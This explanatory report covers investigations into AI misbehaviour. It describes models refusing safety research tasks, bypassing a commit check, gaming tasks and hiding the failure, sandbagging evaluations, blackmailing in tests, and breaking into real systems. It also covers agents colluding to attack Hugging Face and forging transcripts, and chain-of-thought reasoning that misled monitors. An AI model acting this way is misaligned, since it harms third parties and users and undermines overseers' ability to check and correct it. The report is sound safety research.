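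Refusals can look suspicious too. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests of three Claude models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. None of them sabotaged the research, but Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused certain safety research tasks, citing concerns such as involvement in their own training. A model's refusal to help make AI easier to control is worrying, but when Anthropic investigated similar refusals by the later Opus 4.6, it found that the model may have mistaken the requests for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick it into misbehaving.

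Not every explanation on the list is convincing. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths, and gave it a set of problems to check its progress. Kimi often wrote the answers to those problems into the prompt. When the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They conclude that Kimi had shown poor judgement rather than deliberately gaming the test. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on cheating after every turn.

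The researchers acknowledge that they chose the cases to prove that alarming behaviour can be harmless, so the list can't show how often it is. Many of the cases are also staged tests, and the design of a test can create the confusion. In one test, a line in the prompt that encouraged the model to think about its own goals accounted for most of the blackmail.

### Reading the reasoning, then changing the situation

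The 2026 paper *Model Forensics*, earlier titled *Model Incrimination*, describes a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers, and list possible motives. They then edit the prompt or the model's surroundings and check whether the behaviour changes as each motive predicts. Nobody can look up the true motive, so the researchers rely on agreement between independent experiments.

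*Why did my model do that* (2026), an earlier study by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, contains a good example of the method. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email in which a company in Myanmar sought money from investors. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client used the company's product for mass surveillance. Kimi added concerns about this to the email in 65% of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the legal review with mundane content, which confirmed that the surveillance was the trigger.

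Kimi's reasoning mentioned several motives, including ethics, the law and fairness to the investors. The researchers removed the material behind each one in turn. Removing the ethical content cut the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single edit, and the rate came close to zero only when they removed several things together. They also kept the content the same and changed who would receive the email:

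| Recipient | Share of runs in which Kimi disclosed the problem |
| --- | --- |
| Company's board | 88% |
| Investors | 65% |
| Prospective buyer of the company | 56% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Regulator | 23% |
| Landlord | 11% |

If Kimi had mainly wanted to expose wrongdoing, the rates for the reporter and the regulator should be among the highest. Instead, the rate rises roughly with how much money the recipient could lose. The reasoning often mentions human rights, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed this pattern.

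The experiment also shows how a single edit can mislead. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the disclosure rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be due to chance. But after the researchers had removed the other main reasons for disclosure, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%. A team that had tested only the change of country would have concluded that the country didn't matter. Other edits mislead because they remove only part of a factor or accidentally change something else.

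The paper applies the protocol to six simulated tasks in which models do something concerning. In a close variant of one of the earlier study's tasks, DeepSeek R1 did badly on a maths test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. R1 often took this passage as an instruction to do badly. Another of the six is the Kimi case described below. One of the paper's main findings is that reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the intended work, is strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones.

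The earlier study also covered two other kinds of misbehaviour, cheating at a guessing game and deception about a sabotaged evaluation. R1 deceived people about the sabotage in 46.9% of runs when it read that a previous copy of itself was responsible, and in 7.4% when it read that a whistleblowing developer was. The rate was apparently higher in the first case because R1 was trying to be consistent with the earlier copy. Few investigators would have thought to test for that motive without reading R1's reasoning.

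### Kimi and the blocked commit

In the paper's study of laziness, the researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking a routine programming job. It had to set up a type checker, a program that finds a common kind of coding error, to block any commit (a saved set of changes) that failed the check. Then it had to commit a small file. The existing code was full of type errors, so the new check blocked Kimi's own commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

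In these runs, Kimi's reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and claims that its approach was more proper than the user's. This suggests laziness followed by an excuse. But Kimi might have honestly believed that the user didn't want it to touch the old errors, so the researchers looked for predictions that would distinguish the two explanations.

If Kimi was avoiding work, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly. This doesn't rule out an honest misunderstanding, because a model could reasonably think that a small request covers five repairs but not five hundred. So the researchers also described the situation to Kimi in the third person and asked what should be done. If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes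 have said to leave the errors unfixed. It never did, and the researchers concluded that the shortcut was intentional.

The third-person answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same model's answers about the guessing game depended on how it was asked. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and it sometimes read the file that contained the answer. It called reading the file legitimate 80% of the time when Singh and colleagues asked about this as a continuation of its own run, but never when they showed it the run from outside. Kimi's answers as an outsider therefore show what it can recognize, which may differ from what it had concluded while doing the task.

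For the shortcut to count as misalignment, Kimi also had to know that the user would disapprove. To test this, the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow review would miss the shortcut, and a broad one would reveal it. They reasoned that if Kimi was concealing something, it would choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors, but it did not.

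The researchers therefore report real laziness but no substantial evidence of misalignment, and add that they could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognized that it was in a test, or found the review options confusing. It may also have been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. The last possibility is serious because the definition doesn't require a cover-up. Many people skip a chore knowing that it will annoy someone, and don't try to hide it. The result is closer to "unable to tell" than to "no misalignment". WWA's researchers try to keep the same distinction when a drought record shows no trend.

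A later study, *Why do models task game*, examined newer models in several settings, including a similar blocked commit. Task gaming means making a task look finished when it isn't. In one setting, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and it learned that the automatic test of both requirements was temporarily off. The study found that the model's beliefs about oversight affected whether it would submit work that failed. That is hard to explain as an honest mistake, since a model that believed it had succeeded would have little reason to act differently when no one was checking.

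The investigators examined one such run in detail. The model noticed the missing test early on and twice decided not to exploit it. After reverting all its work and starting again, it submitted a version that was fast enough but whose output matched the original only 7.7% of the time. It reasoned that the instructions "don't explicitly say the output must match", and it left the problem out of its description of the change. This happened in 2 of 77 runs. The model had earlier written that the output should stay the same, so it knew the user's intent at one point but had convinced itself otherwise by the end. Whether this counts as misalignment under the narrow definition depends on which point in the run the investigator judges.

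### The dispute over o3

The hardest disagreement so far is about o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier paper on reducing scheming, found that o3 sometimes sandbagged, meaning that it deliberately did badly on a test. In this test, which was like R1's, the model read in a document that if it scored above 50% on arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of the subject.

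Singh and colleagues had developed two sets of edits for R1, meant to remove any impression that the user wanted a low score, but without telling the model to do well. One added a note to the document saying that the developers were taking out the threshold so that models would not see it, although the policy still applied. The other removed a confusing opening sentence about deployment, lengthened the document, and marked the passage as meant for developers only. Both sets of edits also eliminated sandbagging in o3. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions fully explained both models' behaviour.

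A co-author of the anti-scheming paper objected in the comments. The researchers had varied the consequence of a high score, and o3 sandbagged when the consequence affected its deployment or its knowledge, but not otherwise. The co-author argued that if o3 had simply mistaken the document for an instruction, the other consequences should have confused it too.

One of the study's researchers replied that only a threat about deployment would confuse the model, because it conflicted with the opening of the user's request, which said the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. The critic then collected more data, with 200 runs for each condition, including versions of the request without that sentence. In many of these versions, o3 still sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge, but it did not sandbag significantly for the unrelated consequences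 in any of them. The study's researcher accepted that this answered the objection.

Singh's team also withdrew the phrase "fully explained", calling it an oversight, and said they had not investigated o3 rigorously. They still considered confusion consistent with o3's behavior in their own version of the test, though far from proven. The critic claimed only that confusion can't explain all of o3's sandbagging.

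The critic's argument is stronger. If a behaviour stops when a factor is removed, that factor was necessary in that setting, but it may not have been the only cause. Some heat deaths require both warming and a lack of air conditioning, and o3 may likewise have sandbagged only when it had both a reason to avoid a high score and an excuse to do so. Taking away the excuse would then stop the behaviour without removing the reason.

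The critic also worried that investigators can nearly always find some edit that makes misbehaviour disappear, and then report that the model was confused. That doesn't quite describe this case, because the researchers wrote the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 without further adjustment. But the danger is real for a company that would prefer not to find its model misaligned. The critic expects models to reason their way into believing that the user wanted the bad behaviour. Investigators would then find it easiest to conclude that the model was confused, and would sometimes be wrong.

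Shared standards might shorten such disputes. *Position* (2026), a paper about research that describes models' misbehaviour in human terms, proposes a scale of evidence levels and a diagnostic checklist for claims about misalignment. Agreed levels might have prevented the claim, made after two edits, that o3's behaviour was "fully explained", though they would not have shown what motivated o3.

### Where an investigation can fail

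In every case Singh and colleagues studied, the explanation was less alarming than the original behaviour. A comment on the study, partly written by Claude, raises the question of whether the methods are good at detecting scheming or only at explaining it away. Nobody can tell until someone tries them on a model known to scheme.

The forensics researchers suggest creating such a model. They would take two models that perform the same harmful action, one on purpose and one by accident, and test whether an investigator finds only the first misaligned. In a rough trial, a model had to pay back a friend. For the deliberate version, the researchers secretly instructed the model to send the money to an address one letter different from the friend's. For the accidental version, they let a model pay the friend normally, then edited its record so that the wrong address appeared everywhere. This seems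 the most important next step, because until investigators can pass such a test, their failure to find misalignment is weak evidence that there was none.

Real incidents are harder to investigate than staged ones. To rerun an incident, investigators need at least the full record of messages and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even then, the model may have used live websites or services that have since changed. The researchers suggest having another language model imitate the missing replies, but if the imitation is poor, the rerun may show how the model responds to a strange website rather than what it did in the incident. Investigations also take a lot of work, so a company whose monitoring raises many false alarms won't be able to examine most of them.

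A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In the email experiment, Kimi K2.5 acted almost identically whether or not it wrote that the situation might be a simulation. A commenter pointed out that Kimi might always have known it was being tested and only sometimes written it down. One of the researchers replied, without settling the question, that this wouldn't easily explain why Kimi mentioned being tested in about 7% of runs in their experiment and about 25% in a different one by AISI.

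AISI has tried to make its tests harder to recognize. It built a more realistic simulation of a coding assistant inside an AI company and ran real tasks from its own staff through it. Models could not reliably tell these runs from the original records. But when AISI asked them to compare its alignment tests with ordinary use, they could still tell the two apart by their subject matter. This is hard to fix, because a test of whether a model will sabotage safety research has to involve safety research.

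The chain of thought is the most useful evidence, but also the easiest to misread. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The reasoning can also lack any sign of what investigators are looking for. In the task-gaming study, models that misrepresented their work often planned no deception beforehand, and typically wrote only something like "Let me summarize what I've done." The researchers couldn't tell how much of this was intent to deceive and how much was a habit that happened to deceive.

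Future models may write reasoning that is harder to read, or reason in a form that people can't read at all. Some researchers think this would be acceptable as long as a monitoring system could still answer questions about what a model is likely to do. In comments that the essay draws on, Rohin Shah argues that even a monitor that answered every yes-or-no question perfectly would not be enough, because investigators need the chain of thought to work out which questions to ask. With such a monitor, someone could have asked whether R1 was trying to protect itself and received a reliable "no", without thinking to ask whether it was trying to agree with an earlier copy of itself.

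## What the investigations of the 2026 AI intrusions found

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills, and investigators had to apply these methods to actual harm. Four of the best-documented intrusions involved Anthropic's models. Anthropic first described three of the four as closer to operational failures, then found misalignment after rerunning the models with edited records.

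### Four intrusions by Claude models

All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that normally stop Claude from carrying out cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests. The instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack.

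| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
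| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system, then stopped | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company's name |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an unrelated organization's system after trying and failing to abort the task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

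### How the finding changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the first three intrusions. Anthropic called them closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have believed that the real systems they attacked were part of the simulation. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also identified two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions.

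Anthropic published the full analysis on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It also disclosed the Opus 4.6 intrusion, which the original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

The July conclusion relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, which regularly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic later found that the same reasoning could mislead an automated monitor into treating the environment as simulated. A monitor that read everything Mythos 5 wrote flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

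Anthropic still thinks the intrusions would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Misalignment could also have been a cause, because the intrusions required both an open connection and a model that used it.

### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5. To find out whether the model could have recognized the real internet, researchers showed separate copies of it each result the original had received, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 clearly labelled about 1% that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

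Part of this gap is reasonable. The copies were answering a direct question, and they had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. A pilot in a flight simulator is also right to assume that a realistic engine noise is fake. But the belief should weaken as evidence against it builds up. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet. The odds drop from about 1,000 to 1 to roughly even. In practice, the signs are not fully independent, because a good simulation would fake many of them at once, but they should still make the model less sure that it is in a simulation.

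Mythos 5, by contrast, mostly became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model about this. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the malicious software, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The share had fallen to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the software, around action 1,400.

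Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not see. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead.

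Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave a weak hint of unspoken doubt. The model wrote that its environment was simulated for 234 actions, and in 44 of them the tools detected a signal that the environment was real. But these tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

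### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

The strongest evidence comes from resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in the recorded transcript, often after an edit, to see how often it does the same thing again. Like a storyline study of a storm, resampling keeps the circumstances the same, in this case the instructions and the model's earlier actions, so a difference in behaviour between the edited and unedited reruns should come from the edit.

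Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before the model committed to publishing the software. About 11% of unedited reruns included a statement that the target might be real, and in about 45% the model went ahead with actions against outside systems. When the researchers added technical details that made the target look more clearly real, such statements appeared in 88% of reruns, but the model still went ahead in about 45%. Details that made the target look fake did not change that share much either.

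This edit separates what the model says about its situation from what it does. If doubts about the simulation had been enough to hold Mythos 5 back, it should have gone ahead in far fewer reruns once it expressed such doubts in nearly all of them.

In a stronger edit, the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not an imitation, to test whether the model would treat a real target differently from a simulated one. The model then took the original action in 0% of reruns, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model indifferent to real harm would have had little reason to make that switch.

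Mythos 5 needed near certainty that a target was real before it would stop, and it went ahead even when it had just written that the target might be real. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which seems fair, because the possibility that the target was real should have been enough reason to stop.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model knew it was attacking a real target. The 88% includes reruns in which the model only mentioned that the target might be real. When the researchers asked the model directly in edited reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in only 17%, compared with 10% without the edit, and the margins of error overlapped. In most of the reruns that mentioned the possibility, the model may still have thought a simulation was more likely. The case is therefore unsettled under the narrow definition of misalignment, which requires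 the model to know that it is violating the user's intent.

### The effect of what the model had already done

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. To test this, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope and varied how many steps the model took between reading the reminder and reaching the harmful action.

| Steps between the reminder and the action | Share of reruns that stopped |
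| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The wording is the same in every row except the last, so the decline shows how quickly a few steps of the model's own activity can override an instruction. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The pattern also suggests that a rule at the start of a run lasting many hours would not have been reliable protection, though the original instructions contained no such rule.

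### A model that stopped by luck

From the record, the internal research model seems to have behaved better. After its target shut down, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a replica, attacked a neighbouring system, and stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.

Resampling made this much less reassuring. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it recognized the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, it never stopped, so the name mattered. When they inserted a statement that the situation was real into the model's reasoning, it always stopped.

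The 5.5% is more worrying if a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing, because it might then never stop. If instead each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and about a 94% chance within 500. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model also seems to have misread the evidence in a way that favoured continuing. Separate copies judged 66% of the signs it had examined to be real, while the model itself had judged 31% to be real at the time. In 75% of reruns of that period, it concluded that it was in a simulation. When the researchers added an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, it abandoned the exercise every time within four steps of losing its target. Pressure to finish a task that had become impossible therefore probably contributed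 a lot to the intrusion.

There is similar evidence from the early version of Opus 4.6. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable, and when it tried to abandon the task, the command did not work. It tried seven more times. Anthropic is therefore less concerned about this intrusion, but has not studied it as closely as the others.

### Opus 4.7 and permission

When asked, Opus 4.7 identified the company as real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also answered that it had permission to access the company's system. It reasoned that the system was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. It questioned this in only 1.5% of reruns.

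Researchers therefore edited the record in two ways, adding evidence either that the company was real or that the model had no permission.

| Edit to the record | Reruns that accessed the company's system | Reruns that scanned it, changed it or tried to get around its login |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
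| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The registration record changed almost nothing, as expected if the model already knew the company was real. The notice about permission cut access by two thirds, and in most of the reruns where the model still gained access, it only read data. This fits a model that had carelessly assumed it was authorized and would mostly drop that assumption when something contradicted it. Mythos 5 received comparable hints about the fact that mattered in its case, but they made no clear difference to its behavior.

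The comparison is imperfect because a notice forbidding access is close to an instruction, whereas a sign that a system is real leaves the model to work out that it should stop. Mythos 5 also usually stopped when it had just read an explicit instruction. Still, Opus 4.7's behaviour is easier to explain as negligence than as determination to continue. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

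### How far to trust the reruns

Anthropic lists several weaknesses in its methods. The reruns begin partway through the record, so a model may continue misbehaving partly because it has just read pages of its own misbehaviour. In longer reruns, another Claude model imitates the replies of the outside systems. AI models graded most of the results, and people checked only some of the grades. Grading errors have the least effect on comparisons between edited and unedited reruns, because a grader that is too strict is probably too strict in both. The difference between 69% and 23% for Opus 4.7 is therefore more reliable than either figure alone.

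The answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording. "What's going on?" often got a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Anthropic still says it trusts the chain of thought and these answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is surprising, because the July report made the mistake of taking the chain of thought at face value. Resampling has its own problems, but it doesn't depend on the model describing its reasons accurately.

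Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account.

### A second incident with Mythos 5

The finding that an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5 applies to one action at one point in one transcript, and a separate incident suggests that it doesn't hold in every case.

The UK's AISI had also tested Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes one of them. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer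 into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

AISI and Anthropic published investigations on 23 October. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from one point in the transcript, the model began the attack 83% of the time. AISI found that the model continued even after repeatedly receiving information that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. It often acknowledged that it could cause harm and went on anyway, although its reasoning also frequently treated real targets as simulated.

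This is more serious than the September result, because a model that has been plainly corrected is unlikely to still be making an honest mistake. The two experiments used different situations and wording, and the model may have been more committed to its plan in one than in the other. The September figure of 0% therefore doesn't show that telling Mythos 5 the truth is enough to stop it.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

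A much larger intrusion came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

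Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined why the agents behaved as they did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and to more than 70,000 messages and files.

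The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Stolen answers would have been of little use, because within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any task. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve that way, so they set out to fool the scorer and hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how.

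The agents were wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, and an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had. The attack therefore probably depended on the false belief that it would help the agents cheat. It still wasn't an honest mistake, because they recognized that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task.

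Self-interest does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own results because the information would help others, and many joined the attack out of a general inclination to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

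The seven hundred participants are weaker evidence about the research model's character than seven hundred independent cases would be, because nearly all of them were copies of one model reading the same messages. Neighbouring weather stations in a heatwave similarly provide many readings of one event. A fresh set of agents with different first messages might have behaved differently.

### A detailed record without reruns

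The Hugging Face investigators had much more to read than Anthropic did, but they could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators inferred the motive from what the agents wrote and did, much as a climate scientist might study a long weather record without a climate model. With access to the model, they could have tested their explanation directly by rerunning it with an edit stating that nobody would check the transcripts. If they were right, most agents should then have submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone.

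The written evidence is still good, because the agents had to explain their plans to one another to cooperate, and their behaviour was consistent with what they wrote. For instance, one of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the benchmark, and appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

The record is not completely reliable. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show a false result, and at least 96 contain clear signs of it. All the cases the investigators found were small trials, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to notice.

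There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge considering whether a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, which affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text. In August, OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on their work. Wijk and colleagues did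 not see that report before publication or check its claims.

### Looking for the cause in training

Knowing what a model was trying to do does not explain why it had that tendency. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of why. Anthropic tried to answer it for Mythos 5 and found no single root cause.

The researchers first looked for biased reasoning in the records of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In the most common form, a model broke a rule after reasoning that the tests would not check for the violation. The rate did not rise during training, so the rewards do not seem to have strengthened the habit. This is weaker evidence about where the habit came from, because a model could have acquired it before reinforcement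 learning.

Tasks on imitation websites provided a more specific clue. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Many of these episodes involved tasks that a flaw had made impossible to complete as intended. The model was right that its training settings were simulated, and a model trained almost entirely in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This explanation is plausible, but the behaviour became less common during training, which would be unexpected if the rewards were encouraging it.

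Anthropic also compared different versions of the model. Before release, it had trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises that taught it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task could not be done, and another version without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

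In a later experiment, the researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and trained it with a broader set of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same copy, scored 4.1. This comparison is the nearest equivalent to a counterfactual climate in these investigations, because both models were trained identically up to that copy.

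The experiment suggests that better training would have made Mythos 5 less prone to this reasoning in simulated tests. It doesn't show that better training would have prevented the intrusion, or where the tendency came from.

Another experiment looked at reward hacking. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its ordinary models, none of which carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%. This kind of training can therefore lead a model to attack in a simulation. Finding out whether it explains what OpenAI's agents did would require access to OpenAI's training data.

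### Independent investigation

METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack, and the investigation did not cover causes in training. One commenter on the forum version of the report argued that companies should give investigators the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and that the law should require it if they refuse.

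Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four of its intrusions. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended.

A search of news coverage from mid-October onwards found no METR report on these intrusions. METR published two other pieces on Anthropic in that period. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own August risk report. The other, published in November, studied how Anthropic uses AI in its research, and The Indian Express describes this study as separate from the investigation of the intrusions.

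For now, the September assessment's finding that Mythos 5 was misaligned rests on Anthropic's own experiments. A company has an interest in finding that its model was confused rather than misaligned, so this finding is more credible than the July conclusion was. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check its interpretation of the model's reasoning. Repeating the reruns is harder because only selected organizations have access to the model.

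## Whether a probability ratio for misalignment makes sense

A probability ratio needs two rates for the same event, one with the suspected cause and one without it. After a flood, climate scientists have to estimate both from records and simulations, whereas investigators of an AI incident can sometimes measure both by running models many times. Anthropic and other researchers have published several such pairs of rates, but only the rates, so the ratios and fractions below are this report's own calculations.

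### One formula, three answers

After the intrusions of 2026, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. It counted a run as harmful if the model did something severe, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

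*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and could blackmail someone. It chose blackmail in 86% of runs when its prompt told it to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% when researchers removed that instruction.

Anthropic believes that none of the four real intrusions would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. In that comparison, p0 would be zero.

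| What changes | Rate before the change | Rate after it | Probability ratio | Fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model, from Mythos 5 to a newer one | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| One instruction in the prompt | 86% | 18% | 4.8 | 0.79 |
| The open internet connection | it happened | 0%, by Anthropic's judgement | infinite | 1 |

Each fraction depends on what the researchers changed. Replacing Mythos 5 would have prevented about 63% of the harmful runs in the simulated exercise. Deleting one sentence would have prevented 79% of the blackmail. Isolating the test computers would have prevented every intrusion. A critic of the company could quote the 63% as the share due to misalignment, and the company's lawyer could reply that a configuration error accounts for 100%, without either making an arithmetic error.

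These figures come from different events, but the fractions for a single event can also add up to more than one, as they do for heat deaths. *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, whom the essay credits with the blackmail result, provides an example. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a spreadsheet of budget options, the cheapest of which was to delete Gemini itself, and counted how often it falsified the data. It did so in 3% of runs, and in 59% when they added a passage from the instructions of Comet, an AI web browser. They then kept the passage and changed other parts of the situation one at a time.

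| Change | Runs with falsified data | Fraction of the 59% prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the Comet passage | 3% | 0.95 |
| Remove the threat of deletion | 3% | 0.95 |
| Make Gemini's analysis one input among many | 7% | 0.88 |
| Remove the tool for editing files | 7% | 0.88 |
| Remove all the tools | 63% | about 0 |

The first four fractions add up to about 3.7, because nearly all the falsified reports needed all four conditions.

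The last two rows are a bigger problem, because removing one tool almost ended the behaviour but removing every tool brought it back. The fraction due to the tools is therefore either 0.88 or zero, depending on how many the researchers remove. Hannart and colleagues' assumption that a cause never prevents the event is usually reasonable for heatwaves, but it isn't safe for edits to a model's surroundings.

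### Which model to compare with

Climate scientists agree on which counterfactual to use, but nobody has a version of Mythos 5 that everyone accepts as fully aligned. The 30% in the first table is just the rate for two newer models from the same company.

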